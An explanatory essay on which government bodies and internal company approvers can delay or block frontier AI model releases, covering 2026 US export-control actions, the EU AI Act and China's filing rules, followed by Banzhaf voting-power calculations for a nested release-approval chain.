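Commerce could reply that a model's answers can be enough, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. But in a similar case, the export rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges it on the same grounds.

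Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and no other department had to consent to taking the models offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global's account of the hearing (2026), he said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters.

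#### How the restriction ended

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

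Accounts differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Spencer Fane counts 18 days and De Mooy counts 19, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it to two weeks. Anthropic's dates explain the one-day difference. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable 5's users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

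Lutnick's withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. The government's power to restrict models also led Anthropic to promise designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

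### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) identified them as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

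OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It said the government had requested the staggered launch. OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Under the internal rules, the chief executive could presumably have approved a wider release that day.

Accounts of the preview differ on whether the government was an approver. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear the customers. Officials could veto each customer if OpenAI had to wait for an answer on each name, but they were only being informed if OpenAI just sent them a list.

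It is also unclear who ended the restriction. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department approved the wider release after further government testing. But in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, a White House official disputed that the administration had approved or cleared anything, saying that a company doesn't need permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not specify the changes.

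OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. No one has identified a legal order behind the delay. OpenAI complied with a White House request, and officials then dropped the restriction, whether or not anyone formally approved the release.

### Whether the threat of export controls amounts to a veto

The US government has no formal veto over releases. Compliance with Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and De Mooy argues that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models for review unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

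A company that refuses could still face limits on releasing its models. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat makes the voluntary scheme coercive.

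The GPT-5.6 release supports that reading but doesn't prove it. The invented company released its model against the agency's advice. OpenAI faced a similar choice while a competitor's model was offline under a government order, and it waited. OpenAI said a short preview was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. A company that feared an order could have said the same, and so could one that only wanted good relations with the officials writing the new rules.

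Even so, the threat is weaker than a veto in several ways.

- Export controls apply to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for Americans too because it couldn't tell who was who. A company that could verify nationality might keep its American customers, although it would still have to keep its foreign employees away from the model.
- A court might decide that using a model is not an export. Commerce would then need another legal basis for an order of this kind.
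- Officials have to act. Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the letter arrived, and it would have stayed there if Commerce had done nothing.

The most important difference is probably that officials have to act for a threat to work. Alert officials who agree with one another can get much the same result from a threat as from a veto, but a required approval holds the model back even when they are busy, divided or unaware of a problem. But nothing in the reported use of these letters suggests that Commerce has to wait for a release. A letter the day before a launch could stop a company from offering a model worldwide until it had a licence.

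Commerce therefore belongs on the list as a body that can restrict a model before or after release, though its legal basis for doing so is contested. For a worldwide release by an American company, the calculation is worth repeating with Commerce as a veto holder. The first calculation describes the law, and the second describes how a company may behave if it expects Commerce to carry out its threat.

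### The European Commission and China's internet regulator

The European Commission can restrict a model, but a developer does not need its consent to launch one. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but it does not have to wait for the Commission's reply before launching the model.

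The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and can itself evaluate a model under Article 92. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are closer to orders, because under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

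These powers cover only the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. This would probably be easier than what Commerce asked of Anthropic, since online companies often limit services by country. In Coleman's terms, the Commission needs the power to initiate, because the model stays available in Europe until the Commission acts.

China comes closest to requiring government approval before a release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test the service before accepting the filing, and they can block a public chatbot's release in mainland China by withholding acceptance. A company that launches without an accepted filing risks an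 order to suspend the service.

However, the rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model, use it internally or offer it only abroad without this registration. Much of the assessment concerns prohibited content, including political content, so registration is not evidence that anyone has tested a model for the cyber or biological risks that most concern US officials.

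### State laws, auditors and embedded evaluators

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official has to approve a release. A company might have to delay a release to finish its report, but it controls how long that takes.

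New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure and incident reports, much like California's. Even under the original ban, the developer would have made the first judgement, and the state could have challenged it afterwards.

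The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force than either state law because it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor under the accord can report that a company has ignored its own controls, but reporting this doesn't stop a release. A company could make its board committee an approver by giving it a vote, but that would be a decision about the company's own rules.

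Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, and they could notice a problem during training, weeks before any release decision. But the two companies have promised them only access, not a vote on whether to release a model.

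Such evaluators' influence will depend a lot on whom they may tell. They are advisers if they can speak only to management, but if they can go to Commerce or the European Commission without the company's permission, they can alert a body with the power to restrict the model.

The table gives an entry for each body. The last column shows what happens if the body does nothing.

| Body | Before release | After release | If it does nothing |
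|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | can block foreign access, on a contested legal basis | the same | the release goes ahead |
| NSA and CAISI | can test if the developer agrees | can advise | the release goes ahead |
| White House offices | can ask for a delay | can ask for limits | the release goes ahead |
| European Commission | receives notice of models with systemic risk | can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | the model stays on the market |
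| Cyberspace Administration of China | can block a public service in mainland China | can have the service suspended | the service can't lawfully launch |
| California, and New York from 2027 | require disclosure | can penalise breaches | the release goes ahead |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | can report | can report | the release goes ahead |
| Embedded evaluators | can examine and advise | can examine and advise | the release goes ahead |
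| UK AI Security Institute | can test if the developer agrees | can advise | the release goes ahead |

### Who tests first

The United States has asked to test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. Neither country's testers have a vote, so the order of testing makes no difference in a calculation based on formal rules. The order can still affect the release decision, because evidence can't change the decision if it arrives afterward.

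Suppose a company sets aside six weeks for outside testing, and the US government uses the first 30 days. The institute then has 12 days before launch instead of 42. It might still find the same flaw, but the company would have less time to fix it and would find it harder to move the launch date. The institute may also receive a different model. If the company changes its safeguards after the American tests, the institute can check whether the changes work but may never see the original problem.

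The wording of Executive Order 14409 already favours the United States. A participating developer gives the US government access to a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a term the public text does not define. If officials count the UK institute as one of those partners, the institute must wait until the American access ends. Otherwise, it could test the model at the same time.

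Which government tests first also matters because the United States can exclude British testers. The order against Fable 5 applied to every foreign national, so a similar order would cover British officials, and Anthropic would need a licence to let them continue. The UK institute has no comparable way to stop American officials from testing an American company's model. If the US government tested a model first and then restricted it, the British testers could lose access before reaching their own conclusions.

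## Writing the chain as a nested vote and calculating each approver's power

To calculate anyone's power, an analyst needs a voting rule for each stage of the chain and a rule for combining the stages. In the invented company from the beginning, five reviewers decide by majority, the chief executive decides alone, and a board committee of three directors decides by majority. The company releases a model only if all three stages approve. No real company has published exactly these rules, so every part of this example chain is an assumption. The chain leaves out the government agency because it is an adviser.

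### Stages as voters

In a nested vote, the members of each stage vote under that stage's own rule, and the stages then act as the voters in an upper vote. *Fair Stable Sets of Simple Games* (Talamàs, 2017) gives the formal definition for stages with no members in common. A group of people *S* wins the nested vote if the stages that *S* can win with its own members form a winning group in the upper vote.

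Three reviewers, the chief executive and two directors can release a model in the example chain, because those six people win all three stages. Without the chief executive, all five reviewers and all three directors win only two stages, so they cannot release it even though they are eight of the nine voters.

Talamàs calls a nested vote a product if a group has to win every stage, and a sum if winning one stage is enough. The United States Congress is a product of the House and the Senate, since a bill needs a majority in both. The example chain is a product too. A company that let either its chief executive or its board committee release a model would use a sum.

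Some votes by a single panel can be rewritten as nested votes. The earlier panel of a chair and two reviewers, with its quota of 3, passes a proposal only if the chair and at least one reviewer agree, so it is a product of two stages, the chair and the pair of reviewers. A majority vote among three equal members can't be broken down this way. Lloyd Shapley, co-creator of the Shapley–Shubik index, proved in 1967 that every yes-or-no vote breaks down in only one way, apart from the order of the voters, much as a whole number has only one set of prime factors.

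The example chain cannot be written as a single weighted vote. Suppose two reviewers, the chief executive and two directors have approved. One more reviewer's approval would clear the release but the third director's would not, so a reviewer would need more weight than a director. If instead three reviewers, the chief executive and one director have approved, another director's approval would clear the release but another reviewer's would not, so a director would need more weight than a reviewer. Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, calls two such voters incomparable, and a weighted vote never contains an incomparable pair. The chain can be written as three weighted votes that must all pass, each giving zero weight to anyone outside its stage.

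*The algebraic structures of social organizations* (Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio, 2025) traces the study of nested votes to a chapter of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book and to a lecture that Shapley gave at Princeton in 1953–54. Shapley later asked how far a theory can treat a firm or a committee as a single player. The same question arises for an AI release, because an analyst often knows that a board committee must approve it but not how many people sit on the committee.

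### The base figures

An approver's vote changes the outcome when it is decisive within their stage and that stage is decisive for the release. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, express a voter's power in a two-stage election as the chance that the voter's stage is decisive, multiplied by the chance that the vote is decisive within the stage given that the stage is decisive. Here, a reviewer's vote is decisive or not depending on the other four reviewers, while the panel's decisiveness depends on the chief executive and the directors. If all nine people vote independently, these two events are independent, so their chances can be calculated separately.

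When every stage must approve, a stage tips the release exactly when all the other stages say yes. The rule for such a chain is therefore:

- power of an approver = chance that the vote tips its own stage × chance that every other stage approves.

A stage's chance of approving is its number of winning groups divided by its total number of groups. Five reviewers can form 32 groups, and 16 have at least three members, so the panel approves with probability 1/2. The chief executive approves with probability 1/2. Three directors can form eight groups, and four have at least two members, so the committee also approves with probability 1/2.

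A reviewer decides the panel's vote when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 3/8 of the time. The chief executive and the committee both approve with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the reviewer's Banzhaf power is 3/8 × 1/4 = 3/32. The chief executive is the only voter in their stage, so their vote decides the release whenever the panel and the committee both approve, which gives them a power of 1/4. A director decides the committee's vote when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The panel and the chief executive both approve with probability 1/4, so the director's power is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

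Direct counting gives the same answer. The nine voters form 512 groups, and 16 × 1 × 4 = 64 of them win. The chief executive is decisive in all 64, each director in 32 and each reviewer in 24. Dividing these counts by 2⁸, or 256, gives 1/4, 1/8 and 3/32. Dividing them instead by the 64 winning groups gives Coleman's power to prevent action, and dividing them by the 448 losing groups gives Coleman's power to initiate it.

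| Approver | Tips own stage | Other stages approve | Banzhaf power | Share of total | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/32 | 8.6% | 3/8 | 3/56 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 22.9% | 1 | 1/7 |
| Each director | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 11.4% | 1/2 | 1/14 |

The nine Banzhaf powers add up to 35/32, which is the average number of decisive voters over all possible votes. Four people were decisive in the vote at the beginning, so it was unusually close.

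The reviewers' individual powers can't be added to get the panel's power as a group. They sum to 15/32, nearly twice the chief executive's 1/4, but if the five reviewers always voted together, they would act as one voter with a veto and have a power of 1/4, the same as the chief executive's. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) warn against this kind of addition in *A Priori Voting Power*. Under the 1958 voting rules of what became the European Union, the powers of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three would have had a power of 0.75.

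If the analyst counts the US Commerce Department as a veto holder, the chain gains a fourth stage with one voter, whose consent every worldwide release requires. This halves the Banzhaf power of every other approver, because Commerce votes no in half of all possible vote combinations. The chief executive's power falls to 1/8, the same as Commerce's, each director's to 1/16 and each reviewer's to 3/64.

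Adding a stage that must also approve leaves each existing approver's power to prevent unchanged, because it multiplies the number of winning groups and the number in which that approver is decisive by the same factor. In an all-must-approve chain, the power to prevent therefore depends only on the rules of the approver's own stage. The chief executive loses only power to initiate, which drops from 1/7 to 1/15. A government veto would make it harder for the company's leaders to get a model released, but no harder for them to stop one.

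### When the powers of the two levels multiply

Treating each stage as a single voter gives the same figures more quickly. The upper vote then has three voters who must all agree, so each has a Banzhaf power of 1/4, as in the earlier table of three equal approvers. Multiplying this by a reviewer's power within the panel, 3/8, gives 3/32 again, and the same method reproduces the other two figures.

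Under the product theorem, a voter's Banzhaf power in a nested vote equals the voter's power within their stage multiplied by the stage's power in the upper vote. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) shows that the theorem depends on balance. A vote is balanced if, however the voters split into two groups, exactly one group can win. The reviewers' majority vote is balanced because any three reviewers can outvote the other two. The 60-vote requirement for most legislation in the US Senate is not balanced, because neither side wins if senators split 55 to 45.

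Balance matters because the calculation for the upper vote assumes that each stage approves half the time, like a voter tossing a fair coin. A balanced stage meets this assumption because it has as many winning groups as losing ones.

Randolph and colleagues state the theorem for hierarchies that are balanced throughout. The example chain is not balanced, because if one group wins the panel and its complement wins the other two stages, neither group can release the model. The product is still correct, because the calculation requires only that each stage approve half the time. Any rule can combine the stages at the top.

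The theorem also works with more than two levels. Randolph and colleagues apply it to Slovenia's National Council, where citizens elect local councillors, local councillors choose national councillors, and the 40 national councillors vote on legislation. For a voter in the municipality of Velenje, the powers at the three levels are 0.00796, 0.13995 and 0.12537, so the voter's power over legislation is their product, about 0.00014. A voter in Ljubljana has about a third of that. Ljubljana has more than six times as many voters as Velenje, but its council has only 45 members to Velenje's 33. Multiplying the powers at each level avoids having to count every possible group among Slovenia's roughly two million voters, which would be impossible.

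The theorem's answer to Shapley's question is useful for release decisions because an analyst who knows that a stage is balanced can calculate the power of everyone outside it without knowing its size. If the board committee grew from three directors to five and still decided by majority, each director's power would fall from 1/8 to 3/32. The reviewers' and the chief executive's powers would stay the same, because the committee would still approve half the time.

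This does not hold for a committee with an even number of members. With four directors and a rule that ties fail, only 5 of the 16 possible groups win, so the chief executive's power would be 1/2 × 5/16 = 5/32 instead of 1/4. When a committee's size is unknown, it is still worth checking whether the number is odd and what happens after a tie.

### Raising the reviewers' quota

Suppose the company requires four of the five reviewers to agree. Only six groups of reviewers now win (the five groups of four and the full panel), so the panel approves with probability 6/32 = 3/16. The chief executive's power becomes 3/16 × 1/2 = 3/32.

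Multiplying the ordinary Banzhaf powers of the two levels would still give the chief executive 1/4, which is now more than two and a half times too high. The directors' figure would be too high by the same factor. Both errors arise because the multiplication assumes that every other stage approves half the time, and the reviewers' panel does not. The reviewers' own figure would be right, since the stages outside their panel still approve half the time.

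| Approver | Banzhaf power, 3 of 5 | Banzhaf power, 4 of 5 | Share, 3 of 5 | Share, 4 of 5 | Power to prevent, 3 of 5 | Power to prevent, 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | 3/32 | 1/16 | 8.6% | 11.4% | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Chief executive | 1/4 | 3/32 | 22.9% | 17.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Each director | 1/8 | 3/64 | 11.4% | 8.6% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Everyone's Banzhaf power falls under the higher quota, because the chain now releases a model in only 3/64 of all possible votes, down from 1/8. The reviewers lose the least, and each reviewer's power to prevent rises from 3/8 to 2/3. A reviewer who wants to stop a release is now in a much stronger position, though someone who looked only at Banzhaf power would think the reviewer had been weakened. The chief executive can still block any release, but the panel now more often blocks it first.

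#### The correction for unbalanced votes

Randolph and colleagues repair the product theorem with their extended Banzhaf power index. The ordinary index gives equal weight to every combination of the other stages' decisions. The extended index weights each combination by the number of ways people could produce it. To count those ways, it multiplies together the number of winning groups in each stage that approves and the number of losing groups in each stage that refuses. Dividing the result by the total number of ways the people in those stages can vote gives a probability.

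The chief executive is decisive only when the panel and the committee both approve. With the higher quota, the panel can approve in 6 ways and the committee in 4, so both approve in 6 × 4 = 24 combinations. The five reviewers and three directors can vote in 32 × 8 = 256 ways, so the chief executive's power is 24/256, the correct 3/32. Randolph and colleagues prove that multiplying the extended powers at each level always gives the exact Banzhaf power, balanced or not. For a chain in which every stage must approve, this is the same as the rule used above with each stage's true chance of approving. The extended index also covers chains with other upper rules and more levels.

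#### How much computation it saves

The main benefit of both methods is speed. The number of groups doubles with every extra voter, so a direct count soon becomes impractical. Three committees of 11 people can form 2³³ groups, about 8.6 billion. Counting stage by stage requires examining only 3 × 2,048 groups, plus the eight combinations of stages.

Calculating an approver's power takes more work in an unbalanced hierarchy than in a balanced one. In a balanced hierarchy, an analyst needs only the votes on the path between that approver and the top. The extended index for unbalanced hierarchies also requires the number of winning and losing groups in every other part of the hierarchy.

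Randolph and colleagues compared the methods on sentences from customer reviews, treating each word as a voter on whether the sentence is positive. For ten-word sentences, a direct count took 700 seconds, the simple product took 4.3 and the extended version took 5.8. The extended version came closer than the simple product to the directly counted values, but it was not exact on these sentences because the meaning of a sentence does not always follow from the meanings of its phrases. A spreadsheet can handle the 512 groups of the example chain, so the time saved matters only when a chain includes a full board or several large panels.

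### Why composition singles out Banzhaf power

The product theorem is also an argument for choosing Banzhaf power over other measures. Dubey, Einy and Haimanko (2005), in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index*, set out three conditions, or axioms, for a measure of voting power:

- Positivity: no voter has negative power, and at least one has positive power.
- Transfer: if a change in the rules turns some losing groups into winning ones, the change in each voter's power depends only on which groups those are.
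- Composition: a voter's power in a nested vote is the voter's power within the stage multiplied by the power of the stage's delegate in the vote among delegates.

They prove that the Banzhaf index is the only measure that satisfies all three, and they call composition the most crucial. Composition is useful because the result doesn't depend on the level of detail. For example, the chief executive's power is the same whether an analyst draws the board committee as one box or as three directors.

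The Shapley–Shubik index fails this test. In the upper vote, all three stages must agree, so each has an index of 1/3. The chief executive is the only voter in one stage, so composition would require the chief executive's index to be 1/3 too, but counting all the orders in which the nine voters can join gives 8/21, or 38.1 per cent. Each director's index is 10.7 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent from the product, and each reviewer's is 6.0 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent.

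The discrepancy arises because a committee usually reaches its majority near the middle of a random joining order, whereas a single voter may join at any point. A chief executive who joins in the second half of the order will probably find both committees already in favour. If the committees were very large, the chief executive's index would approach 1/2, even though all three stages must still agree.

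According to Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio, Shapley knew that his measure was not compatible with composition. The mathematician Guillermo Owen introduced a variant in 1977 that is. Banzhaf shares can't be multiplied across levels either. A reviewer has 1/5 of the power within the panel and the panel has 1/3 of the power in the upper vote, but the reviewer's share of the total is 8.6 per cent, not the 6.7 per cent that multiplying the shares gives. Multiplying the powers themselves and converting them to shares at the end avoids this error.

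The composition axiom is a good reason to prefer Banzhaf power for release chains, but it does not rule out the alternatives. In its simple form, it applies only to balanced stages, as the four-of-five quota shows. It also assumes that the stages decide independently. An analyst who expects the reviewers and directors to agree with each other has a reason to reject that assumption and therefore the axiom.

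### Real approvers do not toss coins

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that each approver is equally likely to say yes or no. Gelman and colleagues tested that assumption on elections in the United States and Europe, and rejected it. If voters decided by coin toss, the result in a large electorate would almost always be close to 50 per cent, and the chance of casting a decisive vote would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. In the real elections, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. The coin-toss model therefore predicts too many close results in large electorates and overstates their voters' power.

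A release panel is much smaller than an electorate, but the objection still applies. Reviewers who see a model only after months of testing and repair may approve nearly all the models that reach them. Suppose each of the nine people in the example chain approves nine models in ten, independently of the others. The panel then approves 99.1 per cent of the time and the committee 97.2 per cent. The chief executive is decisive in 96 per cent of cases, each director in 16 per cent and each reviewer in 4 per cent. Under the coin-toss assumption, the same rules gave 25, 12.5 and 9.4 per cent.

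Felsenthal and Machover reply, much as Leech does, that Banzhaf power describes the rules rather than the people. Their *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (2003) calls it one component of actual power, calculated without any information about the voters.

They also interpret Banzhaf power as the value of a vote. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rules but nothing about the voters. The outsider should pay at most a member's Banzhaf power times £1 million for the right to cast that member's vote. In the example chain, a release passes with probability 1/8, so the outsider expects to lose £750,000. Casting the chief executive's vote in favour would raise the probability to 1/4 and cut the expected loss to £500,000, so that vote is worth £250,000. A director's vote is worth £125,000 and a reviewer's is worth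 £93,750.

The reply successfully defends the measure, but it gives less support to recommendations based on it. Some voting-power theorists have proposed giving each country or state a weight proportional to the square root of its population, so that citizens have equal Banzhaf power. Gelman and colleagues found that, with realistic voting patterns, weights proportional to population are basically fair, and the square-root rule would give people in large jurisdictions too little power. A company that chose the size of its review panel only to equalise power figures that assume coin-toss voting could make a similar mistake.

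Whether an approver has a veto or is a dummy doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to vote yes. The chief executive in the example chain, for instance, has a veto however often the others say yes. Aziz tests for a veto by checking whether everyone else together would still lose.

To forecast a particular release, the same rule works with estimated chances of approval in place of one half, but these can be multiplied only if the stages decide independently. Voting records can supply the estimates where they exist. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of the online voting system of Germany's Pirate Party, uses both theoretical indices and measures taken from members' past votes. A company could compare the two if it recorded each reviewer's and director's decisions. The economist Stefan Napel has developed a broader framework that averages a player's marginal effect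 on outcomes over assumptions about preferences, behaviour and procedures, and includes the established indices as special cases.

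## Checking whether a minority can decide

The calculations so far treat approvers individually, but those who want a release, or want to stop one, can act together. For any group of fewer than half the approvers, an analyst can check whether the group can force a release when everyone else votes no, and whether it can block one when everyone else votes yes. The analyst can also check whether the group's members have more individual power than they would under a plain majority vote.

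The same rules can let a minority block a release but not force one. In the example chain, forcing a release takes at least six of the nine people (three reviewers, the chief executive and two directors), so no minority can do it. But the chief executive can block a release alone.

### Forcing a release

A minority can force a release if each group decides by majority and a majority of the groups is enough. Suppose a company divides nine reviewers into three panels of three, and any two panels can release a model. Two yes votes carry a panel, so four people, two on each of two panels, can outvote the other five. With five panels of five, three yes votes on each of three panels are enough, so nine people can outvote sixteen.

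With more tiers, an even smaller share of reviewers can decide. Suppose 27 reviewers sit in nine panels of three, every three panels form a division, and each panel, each division and the final vote among divisions is decided by majority. Eight reviewers can then decide the outcome if they make up two members of each of two panels in each of two divisions (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying* (Galam, 2017) gives the general formula. With groups of *r* (an odd number) and *n* tiers, ((*r* + 1)/2)ⁿ voters out of *r*ⁿ can decide.

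| Voters | Arrangement | Yes votes needed in one large vote | Yes votes needed in the nested vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | three groups of three | 5 | 4 (44%) |
| 25 | five groups of five | 13 | 9 (36%) |
| 27 | three tiers of threes | 14 | 8 (30%) |
| 81 | four tiers of threes | 41 | 16 (20%) |

With *n* tiers of majority votes in groups of three, 2ⁿ of the 3ⁿ voters are enough to win. For *N* voters in total, that is *N* to the power log₃2, or about *N*^0.63. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) proves that no smaller group can win in a hierarchy of majority votes where groups on the same tier are the same size. The winning share can be made arbitrarily small, but only by adding tiers. With two tiers of equal groups it stays above a quarter, because the minority needs more than half the votes in more than half the groups.

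That limit doesn't hold when the groups differ in size. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of 1,000 voters in three groups, where two groups have one member each and those two people can outvote the other 998.

The stages of the example chain are also unequal. If the company let any two of the three stages release a model, the chief executive and two directors could release one without any reviewer's support. This would cut the smallest group that can force a release from six people to three. A company might well adopt such a rule in good faith, to stop one slow stage from holding up every launch.

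### Where the votes fall

Nine reviewers can cast four yes votes in 126 ways. The yes votes win only if two panels have two each and the third has none, which happens in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of those ways, or 21 per cent. With eight yes votes among 27 reviewers, only 2,187 of about 2.2 million arrangements win, roughly one in a thousand, so a minority this small is unlikely to win by chance.

A minority can win reliably if someone chooses which panels its members sit on. Suppose four of the nine reviewers favour quick releases and the other five oppose them. A manager who puts two of the four on one panel and two on another gets every model released. If the manager instead puts three on one panel and one on another, no model is released, even though the reviewers and the voting rule are the same. Politicians use the same method when they redraw electoral districts to favour their party.

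Galam argues that nobody could detect such a takeover because, with 81 voters in four tiers, the winning 16 can be placed in more than 14 million ways. His argument is much less convincing for a company with nine reviewers, since anyone who knew their views could check the panels in a minute. Galam also concedes that the model is exaggerated in many respects. Still, the list of approvers should record who assigns reviewers to panels as well as who appoints them.

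### Handing the decision to a committee

A board can let a minority of its members decide even without tiers. If a nine-member board delegates release decisions to a three-member committee that votes by majority, two directors can approve or refuse a release, and the six directors outside the committee have no vote.

The Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, goes further and lets a board set up a committee of just one director. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* notes that a board can delegate almost all of its authority to such a committee.

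Low attendance can also let a minority decide. In Delaware, a majority of a committee's members must normally be present for it to act, but the company can lower that requirement to one third, according to the text quoted in National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* If a majority of those present decides, one director on a committee of three could then release a model when no one else attends.

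A full board can also act through a minority of its members. Cal Corporate Law's *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* describes a California company with seven directors, four of whom attend a meeting. Three of those four can make most decisions. Three would also be enough on a nine-member board with five present.

Those three directors could not set up a committee, however, because California requires a majority of all the board's seats for that. On a nine-member board, at least five directors would have to agree to delegate. After that one vote, two members of a three-person committee could decide each later release.

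Directors outside the committee keep some power if the full board can overrule it, but to use that power they have to learn of the decision, call a meeting and win a vote before the launch. An analyst who knows that a board has delegated release decisions should therefore calculate power for the committee first, then repeat the calculation with the full board able to reverse the committee's decisions.

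### Blocking a release

A stage with *m* members that needs *q* yes votes fails once *m* − *q* + 1 of them vote no. If every stage must approve, blocking one stage blocks the release, so the smallest blocking group for the whole chain is the smallest one at any stage. In the example chain, three reviewers, two directors or the chief executive alone can block the release, so the smallest blocking group is one person.

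Raising the reviewers' quota from three to four would let two reviewers block a release, where it now takes three. But the smallest blocking group for the whole chain would still be one person, because the chief executive can block a release alone. To prevent anyone from doing that, a company would have to change the chief executive's stage.

A unanimity rule gives every member of a committee a veto. A Delaware court opinion describes a company whose founder had to approve certain actions in advance. The founder agreed to consent whenever a committee of all eight independent directors, with all eight present, unanimously found an action to be in the company's best interests. Any one director could therefore block the finding, apparently even by missing the meeting, and leave the founder free to refuse.

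The table compares several ways for nine people to decide.

| Rule | Fewest who can force a release | Fewest who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One majority vote of all nine | 5 | 5 |
| Three panels of three, two panels must approve | 4 | 4 |
| Three panels of three, all panels must approve | 6 | 2 |
| Three panels of three, any one panel may approve | 2 | 6 |
| The example chain | 6 | 1 |
| The example chain, but any two stages may approve | 3 | 3 |
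| A board of nine that delegates to a committee of three | 2 | 2 |

In a single vote of nine people with equal weight, the smallest number who can force a release and the smallest number who can block one add up to ten, whatever the quota. Making a release easier to block makes it harder to force by the same amount. Grouping the voters reduces the total to eight under all three rules with panels and to seven in the example chain. A grouped vote can therefore let a small minority force a release and also let a small minority block one, so an analyst has to check both.

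### Whether each member gains power

If the nine people in the example chain decided by a single majority vote, each would have 11.1 per cent of the total Banzhaf power. The chain gives the chief executive about twice that share, each director slightly more, and each reviewer less.

| Approver | Share of total | Banzhaf power | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in a single majority vote of nine | 11.1% | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
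| Chief executive in the chain | 22.9% | 0.250 | 1 | 0.143 |
| Each director in the chain | 11.4% | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| Each reviewer in the chain | 8.6% | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.054 |

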